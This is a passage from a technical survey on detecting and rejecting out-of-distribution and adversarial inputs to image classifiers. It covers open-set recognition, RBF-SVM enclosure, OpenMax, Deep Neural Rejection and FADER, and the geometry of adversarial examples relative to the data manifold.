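| VarRatio | 0.891 | 42% | 0.807 | 73% |

ViM combines logits with the part of the feature vector that falls outside the directions in which ordinary data mostly varies. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to length 1 before computing Mahalanobis distance. VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, is the logarithm of the distance to the nearest class minus the logarithm of the variance of the distances to all classes. An ordinary input tends to be close to one class and far from the rest, which makes that variance large. Lee and Kang chose the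 settings for nearest-neighbour distance and ViM on the test data, so the figures for those two scores are slightly too favourable.

The same score can perform very differently on different networks, which an average doesn't show. Gursoy and Mansard compared 15 existing scores on four ImageNet networks, and none was best on all four. SCALE, which rescales activations before computing the energy, was the best of these on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with an AUROC of 0.889. Its AUROC was only 0.670 on ViT-B/16, a transformer.

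Mistakes in building a benchmark can be just as misleading. Balachandran got an AUROC of 0.326 on a set of scanned documents, worse than guessing, because memos served as the OOD class even though both the network and the detector had been trained on them. After he removed the memos from training and refitted everything, the same detector scored 0.911.

The choice of OOD images matters most. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 scores on a strong network called EVA02-L and reported the best result for each dataset, which favours the detectors because nobody knows beforehand which score will do best. The miss rate was 1.2% for photographs of plants and 16.9% for NINCO, a set of unfamiliar classes that people had checked by hand. Their own dataset consists of 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its thousand classes. One shows a small fish called a Denison barb, which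 ImageNet labels as an electric ray. The miss rate on these images was 65.0%, and the best of the eight classifiers they tested still had a miss rate of 64.4%.

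## Rejection rules that enclose the known classes

The scores in those benchmarks are added to a finished classifier. The classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, and the system then rejects inputs whose scores cross a threshold. Class enclosure instead builds rejection into the classifier. Each class gets a limited region around its training examples, and the classifier rejects any input outside all of the regions.

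The idea comes from open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that may meet classes they never saw in training. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, define the open space of a class as everything farther than a distance $r$ from all of its training examples $x_i$, within a large ball $S_o$ that contains them. The open space risk of a recognition function $f$ is then

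$$\mathcal O=S_o-\bigcup_i B_r(x_i),\qquad R_{\mathcal O}(f)=\frac{\int_{\mathcal O} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $B_r(x_i)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x_i$. If $f$ is 1 where the classifier assigns the class and 0 elsewhere, the risk is the share of the class's territory that lies in open space. In the two-cluster plane, the right class owns everything to the right of $x_1=0$. Suppose the balls around its training examples fill a disc of radius 5 around (2, 0), and $S_o$ has a radius of 100. More than 99% of the territory is then open space. Training should minimise a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary training error, because a classifier could get the risk down to nothing by accepting almost no inputs.

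An early attempt, the 1-vs-Set machine of 2013, added a second boundary parallel to the first. In the plane, for example, the right-hand class might keep only the points with $x_1$ between 0 and 5. The rule then rejects (9, 0) but still accepts (2, 1000). *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the strip between the two boundaries is infinite.

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) proposed a stronger requirement called compact abating probability. The probability of belonging to a class must fall ("abate") as a point moves away from the known data into open space. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) stresses that it must fall in all directions, which rules out the infinite strip. Accepting only points whose probability exceeds a threshold then limits the class to a bounded region, provided the threshold is higher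 than the level where the probability stops falling. For example, if the probability levels off at 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 accepts every point.

Adding a threshold to a classifier does not always achieve this. Bendale and Boult point out that rejecting inputs close to the boundary of a linear classifier leaves the open space risk uncontrolled, as does thresholding the outputs of a convolutional network. They also prove that thresholding any sum of abating functions with non-negative weights controls the risk, and that some threshold reduces it to zero. But they warn that the classifier may hardly generalise at this threshold. A classifier with zero risk accepts nothing farther than $r$ from the nearest training example, and many legitimate inputs may be farther away.

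### Enclosure with a radial kernel

Several of the defences below use a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. Unlike the one-class version, this SVM learns from examples of the class and examples of everything else. The score for a class is

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}+b,$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for examples of the class and −1 for the others, and training chooses the weights $\alpha_i\ge 0$ and the bias $b$. The examples with non-zero weights are the support vectors. Each contributes a bump, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the bumps narrower. The classifier accepts an input into the class if $f(x)>0$.

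Take a single support vector of the class with weight 2, and set $\gamma=1$ and $b=-0.5$. At distance $r$ from the support vector the score is $2e^{-r^2}-0.5$, which is positive as long as

$$r<\sqrt{\ln 4}\approx 1.18.$$

The accepted region is a disc of that radius. With a bias of −1, the disc shrinks to $r<\sqrt{\ln 2}\approx 0.83$. With a bias of +0.1, the score is positive everywhere and the accepted region is the whole space, even though the bump is unchanged.

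Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, prove that an RBF SVM has a bounded accepted region if and only if its bias $b$ is negative. Far from all support vectors, every bump is close to zero, so the sign of $b$ determines whether an input is accepted. (If the bias is exactly zero, the outcome depends on the training data.) Support vectors from other classes don't change this result, since their bumps only lower the score. Ordinary SVM training fits the bias to the data and may well make it positive, so Mendes Júnior and colleagues add a term to the training objective that, given enough weight, forces the bias below zero. A designer can get the same effect after training by accepting only inputs whose score exceeds a threshold $\theta$ larger than $b$.

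Boundedness alone is a weak defence, because the boundary must also be close to the data to stop an attacker. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) argues that deep networks can achieve boundedness with almost no extra work. If the inputs lie in a fixed range and the network applies finitely many bounded operations, its features must lie inside some box, and a rule that rejects everything outside the box has bounded open space risk. But the box may be enormous. In the plane, a square with sides of 1,000 units is bounded and still contains the blind spot at (6, 12).

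The space the boundary is in also matters. Bendale and Boult show that zero risk in a linear projection of the data carries over to the original space. However, a small risk above zero can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions the projection drops. For example, a classifier that uses only the horizontal coordinate of the plane can enclose a class in a short interval, but in the plane that interval is an infinite vertical strip. Every defence in this section draws its boundary around a network's features or some other summary of the input, so even a tight boundary can correspond to a very large set of images or files.

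### What a tighter boundary costs

The single support vector also shows that a smaller disc is harder for an attacker to enter but rejects more legitimate inputs. Suppose the legitimate inputs of the class follow a circular normal distribution centred on the support vector, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the two dimensions. The share of them beyond radius $r$ is $e^{-2r^2}$. An attacker starts three units from the centre and must get inside the disc.

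| Bias | Accepted radius | Accepted area | Legitimate inputs rejected | Distance the attacker must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1.44 | 6.5 | 1.6% | 1.56 |
| −0.5 | 1.18 | 4.4 | 6.3% | 1.82 |
| −1 | 0.83 | 2.2 | 25% | 2.17 |
| −1.5 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 56% | 2.46 |

Each tightening of the rule adds about 0.3 units to the distance the attacker must cover, but the false rejection rate rises steeply. Changing the bias from −0.5 to −1 halves the accepted area and quadruples the false rejection rate. An attacker with a budget of 3 can reach the centre of the disc, so no setting in the table keeps that attacker out.

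How many legitimate inputs a tighter rule rejects depends on the data. If a wide empty margin separates the classes, the designer can reject inputs in most of that margin and lose few legitimate ones. In spaces with many dimensions, however, legitimate inputs tend to be spread thinly, and then even a modest tightening rejects some of them.

### One-and-a-half-class systems

In spam and malware filtering, attackers manipulate malicious inputs to make them look legitimate, so the filter needs to keep the legitimate region small. A one-class SVM trained on legitimate mail does this, but it doesn't use the spam that the designer has already collected. A two-class SVM uses both kinds of mail but can accept inputs as legitimate in regions where it had no training data. *One-and-a-half-class multiple classifier systems for secure learning against evasion attacks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues,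 2015) combines the two approaches.

Their system runs a two-class SVM alongside two one-class SVMs, one trained on legitimate inputs and the other on malicious inputs, so each input gets three scores. A fourth classifier, also a one-class SVM, learns which combinations of scores legitimate inputs produce, and the system blocks inputs with any other combination. For example, a spammer might alter a message so heavily that it resembles neither ordinary mail nor known spam. The two-class SVM may classify it as legitimate with high confidence. But the scores of the two one-class SVMs settle at fixed values far from all training data, and legitimate mail should rarely produce both values together.

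For the spam test, Biggio and colleagues used the first 5,000 messages of the public TREC 2007 collection and recorded which of 500 words each message contained. The attacker could add or remove a limited number of words. For the malware test, they used 2,000 PDF files and counted how often each of 114 keywords occurred. Here the attacker could only add keywords, because removing objects from a PDF tends to corrupt it. In both tests, they measured the share of malicious inputs detected, averaged over settings that blocked fewer than 1% of legitimate inputs, since false alarms do more harm than misses in these applications.

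Without an attack, the combined system and the two-class SVM both detected spam very well, with about equal success. The one-class SVMs did very badly. With 500 word features, a boundary loose enough to let through 99% of legitimate mail also let through most of the spam. When the attacker changed words, the two-class SVM's detection rate dropped sharply and the combined system's declined more slowly. On PDFs, the combined system lost a little accuracy without an attack but clearly outperformed all the other systems under attack. With enough added keywords, even a plain one-class SVM was safer than the two-class one.

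The attack followed the gradient of the complete four-part system, so it took the defence into account. Biggio and colleagues also simulated a weaker attacker, who knew the type of system but had to train a copy on a data set a fifth of the size, labelled by querying the target. Under this weaker attack, the ranking was much the same.

In *Improving the security of image manipulation detection*, Barni, Nowroozi and Tondi (2020) later applied the design to the forensic problem of detecting edited photographs when attackers know the detector completely.

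### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) introduced OpenMax, the first of these systems built for a large deep network. OpenMax replaces the softmax function and adds an "unknown" class whose probability grows with the input's distance from the known classes.

Bendale and Boult measure this distance on the network's logits, one number per class. They reason that the whole list of logits identifies a class better than its largest entry does. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the logits for other sharks, whales and large fish as well as the one for hammerheads, but not the one for baseballs. An artificial image tuned so that the network classifies it as a hammerhead may have the expected hammerhead logit without the rest of this pattern.

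Before classifying new inputs, OpenMax averages the logit vectors of the training images in each class that the network classified correctly. For each class, it then measures how far these images lie from their average and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the 20 largest distances. The fitted curve $F_j(d)$ estimates the probability that an image at distance $d$ is an outlier for class $j$.

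At test time, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits and revises the top $\alpha$ of them. The class in place $i$ keeps only a share $\omega_i$ of its logit $v_i$, and the unknown class collects what the others lose:

$$\omega_i=1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,F_i(d_i),\qquad v_0=\sum_i v_i\,(1-\omega_i).$$

(The algorithm as printed has a decaying exponential in place of $F_i$, which would penalise typical images rather than outliers. The version above matches the paper's explanation.) Softmax then turns all the revised logits, including $v_0$, into probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

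Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives an image logits of 12 and 8 for two classes and 0 for the others. Ordinary softmax gives the first class a probability of about 98%. Suppose also that $\alpha$ is 10 and the outlier probabilities for the two classes are 0.95 and 0.9. The first logit is reduced by 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, to 1.7. The second is reduced by 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, to 2.2. The unknown class receives the total removed, 16.0, as its logit and ends up with a probability above 99.9%.

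Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, which classifies about 57% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. They mixed 50,000 of those images with 15,000 photographs from 360 discarded categories and 15,000 of the evolved or otherwise artificial fooling images that Nguyen and colleagues had produced. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best possible confidence threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no reject option. Most of the advantage over softmax came from the fooling images, whose makers had not tried to get past OpenMax.

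Bendale and Boult left adversarial examples out of their OpenMax experiment because the result would depend on which ones they chose. OpenMax would reject most attacks that disguise one class as a very different one, but it would miss attacks between similar classes. In their example, OpenMax labelled an image of a hammerhead altered to pass for a scuba diver as "unknown", and blurring the image slightly restored the label "hammerhead". They expected the same attack to succeed if it aimed at "great white shark", because the average logits of the two sharks are so similar.

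They also argued that an attacker who wants to avoid rejection must bring the other 999 logits close to their typical values for the target class, which far fewer images can do. That is true, but those images aren't necessarily harder to find, because an attacker who knows the network can compute how every pixel affects every logit, and an image has many more pixels than the network has classes. Melis and colleagues remarked in 2017 that nobody had evaluated OpenMax on adversarial examples built to evade it.

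The proof that OpenMax controls open space risk applies to the space of logits, and one can object that boundedness is easy to achieve there. OpenMax also uses a single average per class, which is a weakness, as it is for Mahalanobis distance, if the images of a class form separate clumps. Bendale and Boult hoped that a good network would map different views of an object to similar logits, and suggested using several averages per class if it did not.

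### The iCub defence

For the iCub robot, Melis and colleagues used a simpler rule. One RBF SVM per object scores the network's features for each camera image. The robot picks the object with the highest score,

$$c^*=\arg\max_k f_k(x)\quad\text{only if}\quad f_{c^*}(x)>0,$$

and if no score is positive, it rejects the image and can ask its human teacher for a label. The defence leaves the deep network untouched and changes only the last stage, which the robot has to retrain regularly anyway as it learns new objects. Melis and colleagues say that RBF SVMs have the compact abating property in general, but by the theorem of Mendes Júnior and colleagues the rule encloses an object only if the bias of its SVM is negative.

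The main data set, iCubWorld28, contains about 20,000 images of 28 objects, four each of seven types such as cups and plates. Telling one cup from another is hard for the robot, so an easier set, iCubWorld7, has only one object of each type. The attack experiments used the first 100 images of each object, or 2,800 images from the larger set and 700 from the smaller one. Melis and colleagues compared a linear SVM, an RBF SVM without the rejection rule and an RBF SVM with it. They plotted security evaluation curves both for attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label and for attacks in which any wrong label would do.

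As the perturbation budget grew, the two classifiers without a reject option lost accuracy at about the same rate. So the radial kernel gives no protection by itself, even though its scores fall off with distance. In most tests, the classifier with the rejection rule lost accuracy more slowly.

Its accuracy even rose at first, before it fell. Melis and colleagues suggest that slightly altered images immediately become blind-spot examples, whose features have left the region of the true class without reaching another, so the system rejects them. With a larger budget, the features drift into the wrong class and become indistinguishable from its ordinary members. The same happens in the two-cluster plane if each class gets a disc of radius 1.5 around its centre. With a budget of 1, the left-class point at (−1, 0) can reach (0, 0), in the gap between the discs. With a budget of 3, it can reach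 (2, 0), where the system accepts it as a member of the right class. The gap stops every attack on this point with a budget below 1.5.

Melis and colleagues then made the rule stricter by moving each SVM's threshold until its false negative rate, the share of its own object's images that it fails to recognise, had risen by 5% on validation images. This made the system significantly more secure but caused it to fail on more unmanipulated images. If the increase means five percentage points, the stricter rule adds at most about five errors per hundred ordinary images, since an image that its own SVM fails to recognise is either rejected or assigned to the wrong object. That may be acceptable for a robot with a teacher beside it, but the same rate would be intolerable in the mail filter that Biggio and colleagues had in mind, which had a limit of 1%.

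The improvement was limited because the attack shifted the robot's features much farther than random noise of the same size did, and a better final stage does not reduce that shift.

### Deep Neural Rejection

An adversarial example that looks normal in the last layer may still look odd in an earlier one. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) built a defence on this possibility in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*. The group, which includes Melis and several other members of the iCub team, calls the earlier single-layer method Neural Rejection.

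Deep Neural Rejection attaches an RBF SVM to each of three layers of a pretrained network. Each SVM classifies the input from the features of its own layer and gives one score per class. With ten classes, another RBF SVM, the combiner, takes the resulting 30 scores and produces a final score for each class. If the highest final score does not exceed a threshold $\theta$, the system rejects the input. Equivalently, rejection is an eleventh class whose score is always $\theta$.

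The three layer SVMs would give unrealistically good scores to their own training examples, so Sotgiu and colleagues trained the combiner on scores for held-out examples. They split the training data into three parts, trained the layer SVMs on two of them and scored the third, and repeated this until every example had scores from SVMs not trained on it.

They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. In each of five runs they trained the SVMs on 10,000 images and attacked 1,000 others. For the digits they used the last three layers of the network, and for CIFAR-10 the last layer and two somewhat earlier ones. They set $\theta$ so that the system rejected 10% of unmanipulated images. The training used no adversarial examples, so the method needs much less computation than detectors that have to generate them.

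The attacker knew the whole defence and searched for the change within the budget that lowered the true class's score and raised another class's score as much as possible. The search ignored the reject class so that it would not end on an image that the system rejects.

As $\varepsilon$ grew from zero, the rejection rate rose because the attacked images first moved away from all the classes. At larger budgets, the rejection rate fell sharply because the images reached the region of another class in every layer the defence monitored. Sotgiu and colleagues consider a test credible only if this drop occurs. An attacker with no limit on $\varepsilon$ could replace the image with a genuine picture of something else, so a curve that never falls to zero probably means that the attack got stuck.

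Both rejection methods beat the undefended network under attack, and Deep Neural Rejection did slightly better than Neural Rejection. On CIFAR-10 at attack budgets from 0.1 to 1, Neural Rejection, which uses a single layer, rejected more images but was still less accurate because it misclassified more of the images it accepted. Sotgiu and colleagues think this suggests that the earlier layers help to draw the boundaries closer to the training classes.

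### Counting a rejection as a success

Sotgiu and colleagues define accuracy in these curves differently with and without an attack. Without an attack, they count every rejection as an error, since the system has failed to recognise an ordinary image. Under attack, they count either a rejection or the true label as correct, since both prevent the attacker from getting a wrong label.

This makes sense for measuring evasion, but the change of rule at $\varepsilon=0$ distorts the start of the curve. Suppose a classifier rejects 10 of 100 ordinary images and mislabels 3 of the rest, giving an accuracy of 87%. If we then change every image by an amount too small to alter any decision, the 10 rejections count as successes and the accuracy rises to 97%. With a false rejection rate of 10%, the change of rule can therefore account for up to ten points of the initial rise. The rejection rate is better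 evidence that small attacks push images out of the known classes, because its definition stays the same at every $\varepsilon$, and it did increase with $\varepsilon$.

A system that rejected everything would also get a perfect score under attack by this rule, so accuracy under attack means little without the false rejection rate. Sotgiu and colleagues plotted the two against each other for a range of thresholds. Raising $\theta$ caught more adversarial examples at each budget but also rejected more ordinary images, as in the table of biases above. Their chosen setting rejects one ordinary image in ten, which is twice the rate used in the benchmarks of anomaly scores and ten times the limit in the spam experiment.

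Whether a rejection is a success for the defence depends on what happens next. An attacker gains little if a person looks at the rejected images, but may want to cause a rejection if it shuts a user out or stops a machine. That attack would still be counted as a success for the defence in the curves.

### FADER and later tests

An RBF SVM compares each new input with all of its support vectors, and training determines how many there are. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) reports that Neural Rejection needed 736 support vectors for handwritten digits and more than 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Deep Neural Rejection's combiner alone needed over 9,000 for the digits.

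FADER (Fast Adversarial Example Rejection) replaces each SVM with a small RBF network. The score is still a weighted sum of bumps plus a bias, but the designer fixes the number of bumps in advance, and they no longer have to be centred on training examples. Training adjusts the position, width and weight of each bump together, so one wide bump can replace many narrow ones. Ten bumps were enough to replace the 736 support vectors, a 73-fold reduction, and on CIFAR-10 the reduction was up to 50-fold.

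Crecchi and colleagues report that this did not reduce accuracy. Their figures support this for the single-layer method, whose accuracy on unmanipulated images went from 98.4% to 98.5% on the digits and from 91.5% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10. The multi-layer method rose from 96.1% to 98.9% on the digits but fell from 91.3% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10. Rejections can't have been counted as errors, because every system rejected 10% of ordinary images and most of these figures are above 90%. The fast versions withstood attacks about as well as the originals.

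The FADER experiments also exposed a difficulty in testing any defence of this kind. When Crecchi and colleagues attacked Deep Neural Rejection, the search often got stuck inside a rejected region, where the same decay that encloses the classes makes the slope almost zero. For a single bump of weight 2 with $\gamma=1$, the slope at a distance of 5 is about $3\times10^{-10}$, which gives an attacker almost no guidance. With $\gamma=0.1$, the slope at the same point is 0.16. Crecchi and colleagues therefore computed the slopes on a copy of the defence with a smaller $\gamma$ and used them to attack the original, which got the search moving again. An attack that stalls makes the defence look stronger than it is, so the 2019 curves, which were produced without this smoothing, may somewhat overstate the defence's robustness.

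Attackers who did not know about the defence did worse. On the digits, their largest changes were sometimes less effective than moderate ones because they pushed the images through the region of the wrong class and beyond it, where the defence rejected them again.

Sotgiu's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Detection-based Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2023), extended FADER to ImageNet10, a ten-class set of larger photographs. It also compared the group's attack, which tries several step sizes at each move, with a standard attack that does not. The group's attack was more effective where the search was difficult, including against Deep Neural Rejection on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Sotgiu found that the defences generally made networks more robust, but helped most against attackers who did not know about the detector.

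## Whether evading inputs really lie far from the training data

Rejecting inputs by their distance from the training data stops evasion if evading inputs lie far from the data in some space, the detector can measure that distance, and ordinary inputs lie close to the data. A better anomaly score helps only with the second condition. If attackers can fool the classifier with inputs that lie among the training data, or if many ordinary inputs lie far from it, even a perfect measure of distance won't separate evading inputs from ordinary ones.

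Researchers often state the first premise in terms of a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and most points there look like static. Pictures of letters differ in relatively few ways, such as slant, size and thickness, so they occupy something like a thin curved sheet. The off-manifold hypothesis is that adversarial examples lie off this sheet.

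### Attacks that leave the data behind

The attacks that Melis and colleagues measured on the iCub changed each image very little. A distance of 10 in pixel space, spread evenly over the 49,152 values in an image, is about 0.05 per value on a scale of 0 to 255. Yet the attacks moved the features by 2.386 on average (standard deviation 0.386), compared with 0.022 (standard deviation 0.002) for random changes of the same size.

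Both figures are distances from the starting point, whereas a detector measures distance from the training data. In the two-cluster plane, a left-class point at (−2, 0) that moves four units can end at (−6, 0), four units from the nearest centre, or at (2, 0), the centre of the right-hand cluster. Calling 2.386 far also requires a comparison, such as with the usual distance between two pictures of the same cup. The experiment does show that an attacker can move a long way in feature space with a tiny change to the image.

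Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance from adversarial examples to the manifold itself. They built a dataset with a known manifold, using a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest image the program could produce from the same letter and font. It was almost always the original test image, so the attack had left the manifold nearly at a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold with a flat space through the original image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

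They explain the right angle with a short argument. Suppose the classifier does equally well everywhere on the manifold near $x$, so that the expected loss $g$ is constant there. Along any path $x(t)$ that stays on the manifold and starts at $x$,

$$0=\frac{d}{dt}\,g(x(t))\Big|_{t=0}=\nabla g(x)\cdot x'(0),$$

so the gradient is perpendicular to every direction within the manifold. An attack that follows the gradient therefore heads straight off it. The argument depends on the constant loss, and it fails wherever the classifier makes mistakes on the manifold.

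This result is less useful for detection than it seems. Almost any change to an image leaves a low-dimensional manifold at nearly a right angle. If the manifold is a flat 50-dimensional space within 784 dimensions, about 97% of the length of a random change lies outside it. The original image is on the manifold, so the altered image can't be farther from the manifold than the size of the change, which the attacker keeps small. Stutz and colleagues also point out that their EMNIST measurement requires the original image, which a detector doesn't have.

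In feature space the distances can be much larger. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that process images and text together, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. On a version of CLIP, nearest-neighbour distance separated the altered images from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.99 on all five image datasets. However, these attacks push an image's feature vector away from its starting point without steering it towards any other image, so it is unsurprising that the vector ends up where there is little data.

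The result also depends on which feature vector the attacker targets. The model ALBEF computes features for the image alone and then combines them with features of the text. When the attack targeted the combined features, nearest-neighbour distance on the image features had an AUROC of 0.519 on ImageNet, close to chance. Catching 95% of the altered images would have meant rejecting 94% of the ordinary ones. On TCL, a similar model, the AUROC fell to 0.329 on one dataset, so altered images tended to score as more ordinary than unaltered ones. Detection also got worse when the attacker took the detector into account.

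Hasanebrahimi and colleagues support their method with a theorem that embeddings well off the manifold are farther, on average, from randomly chosen ordinary embeddings than those on it are, but distance from the manifold does not guarantee this. If the data is spread evenly along a line from −10 to 10, a data point at one end is on average 10 units from the rest, while a point one unit above the middle is only about 5.2 units from them.

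### Copying another image's features

An attacker can also choose where the features end up. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image $x$ and an unrelated guide image $x_g$, then searched for a version of the source whose features at layer $k$ match those of the guide:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x_g)\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

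The constraint limits the change in any pixel value to at most $\varepsilon$, which they usually set to 10 out of 255. In one of their examples, an altered photograph of a car still looks like the same car, but its activations are almost identical to those of a photograph of a dog.

The search makes no use of class labels. Even so, the network gave the altered image the guide's label in 95 of 100 random pairs, and never gave it the source's label. These results are for the 4,096 features just before the class scores in CaffeNet, a close relative of the network that supplies the iCub's features. At the usual budget, the altered image's features were 12% as far from the guide's features as the source's had been.

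A point can lie close to one real image and still be unusual for its neighbourhood, so Sabour and colleagues tested for that too. The altered image and its guide shared all three nearest neighbours in 71% of cases and at least two in 95%. They also fitted a bell-shaped density to 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours, and it described the altered images about as well as it described other real images nearby. A second test, which compared the directions to the neighbours and did not assume a manifold, gave much the same result.

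In these tests, adversarial examples made in the usual way, by searching only for a wrong label, were not close to their nearest neighbours, and the local density described them poorly. The off-manifold hypothesis therefore held for one kind of attack and failed for another on the same network. How far an adversarial example lies from the data depends on what the attacker chooses to optimise.

Feature copying also works on untrained networks. At the same budget, the remaining distance was 26% with random weights and 12% with random orthonormal weights, the latter matching the result after training. Sabour and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's structure is partly responsible.

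The attack often failed on hand-drawn characters and low-resolution images unless the budget was so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also had trouble with a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles. Early layers are harder to copy than late ones. When the search targeted either of two early layers of CaffeNet, 66% of the distance remained at the usual budget.

### Why the features have to change

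If the altered image has exactly the same features as the guide image, so that $\phi(x')=\phi(x_g)$, no detector that uses only these features can tell the two apart. Training the detector on examples of the attack does not help, because its input is still the same for both images.

When the copies are imperfect, a similar limit applies. Let $P$ be the distribution of features for ordinary inputs and $Q$ the distribution for adversarial ones. Their total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one region. For every rejection region $A$,

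$$Q(A)\le P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

$Q(A)$ is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and $P(A)$ is the false rejection rate. If the total variation distance is 0.1 and the designer tolerates a false rejection rate of 5%, no rule can catch more than 15% of the attacks. Sabour and colleagues' neighbourhood tests do not measure this distance or show whether a detector trained on many such images could recognise them.

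To do better, a defence has to use information that $\phi$ has discarded or make the output of $\phi$ harder to change. Earlier layers hold some of the discarded information. When Sabour and colleagues reconstructed images from the activations, the reconstructions from early layers resembled the source and those from late layers resembled the guide. Measuring distance at each layer separately may still miss the attack, since the early features look like those of an ordinary car and the late features like those of an ordinary dog. A method that combines scores from several layers, such as Deep Neural Rejection, could in principle detect the mismatch between them.

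Melis and colleagues suggest the other remedy, retraining the network so that small changes to the input cause only small changes in the features. If the features never move by more than $L$ times the change in the input, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift them by at most $L\varepsilon$, so an attack fails whenever the accepted region of every other class is more than $L\varepsilon$ from the original input's features. The iCub measurements imply that $L$ is at least 0.24 for that robot's network.

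### Errors on the manifold itself

Sabour's images copy another image's features, but their pixels still contain faint artificial noise, so a detector with a good enough model of real photographs might flag them. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies attacks that stay on the data manifold.

The data consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point lies on. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The attack moved a point to increase the loss and put it back on its own sphere after every step, so the result was always a legitimate data point with the same true class.

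The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. A detector that measured distance to the manifold would give all these errors a score of zero. Nearest-neighbour distance would be little better, because such a small step along the sphere hardly changes a point's distance from the training examples.

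A simpler network shows how random testing can miss such errors. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2=1$, where $z$ is a rotated copy of the input. The network classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$ and 1. After the network was trained on a million points, 325 coefficients lay outside that range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. The errors in the coefficients average out on a typical point, but an attacker can prevent this by moving the point towards the directions with the worst coefficients. With unlimited training data, the same network learned the task perfectly.

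Gilmer and colleagues also prove that on this data any classifier with a small but fixed error rate must have errors close to most points. If it misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $n=500$, an error rate of 1% gives 0.10 and an error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23. Making errors 100,000 times rarer thus little more than doubles the distance. The reason is that in many dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, wherever one places the poles. Even if all the errors sit in a single cap around one pole, a cap that holds 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator.

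"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that there is no hope, on its dataset of concentric spheres, of finding a trait that marks adversarial examples as the product of tampering. This may not hold for real data. For handwritten digits, the paper constructs a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. The errors of an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% were at an average distance of only 1.3, so the geometry of the digits does not force errors to be that close. Even on the spheres, the attack found no errors below 100 dimensions.

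On real images, Stutz and colleagues searched for errors on an approximate manifold. For each class they trained a generative model that turns a short code into an image, then varied the code rather than the pixels. The errors they found looked like plausible variations, such as an "8" without its tail. These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and they became rarer, along with ordinary test errors, as the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. More data therefore mainly reduces errors on the manifold, and a detector has a better chance of catching the errors off it that remain. The evidence is weaker for clothing and faces, because the generative models were not good enough to keep every image on the true manifold.

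### How much of the input space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approached the question from the side of the classifier. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the confidence passed that level. They then estimated the set's dimension from the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

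$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

Equal variances in two directions give $d=2$. For the flat ellipse with variances of 4 and 0.25, $d$ is about 1.1, because nearly all of the variation is horizontal.

On CIFAR-10, the region of inputs that a standard network assigned to a class had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while the real photographs of a class had a dimension of about 10. CLIP gave similar results at full resolution, and its region for a prompt of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom". Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower-dimensional regions, but even the most robust network's regions had a dimension of about 250.

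The sampling method probably contributes to these numbers. If confidence passes 90% after a small adjustment, the samples are still mostly the starting noise, which varies in every dimension. A high figure is therefore good evidence that the class region comes close to any starting point, but weaker evidence that it fills most of the volume.

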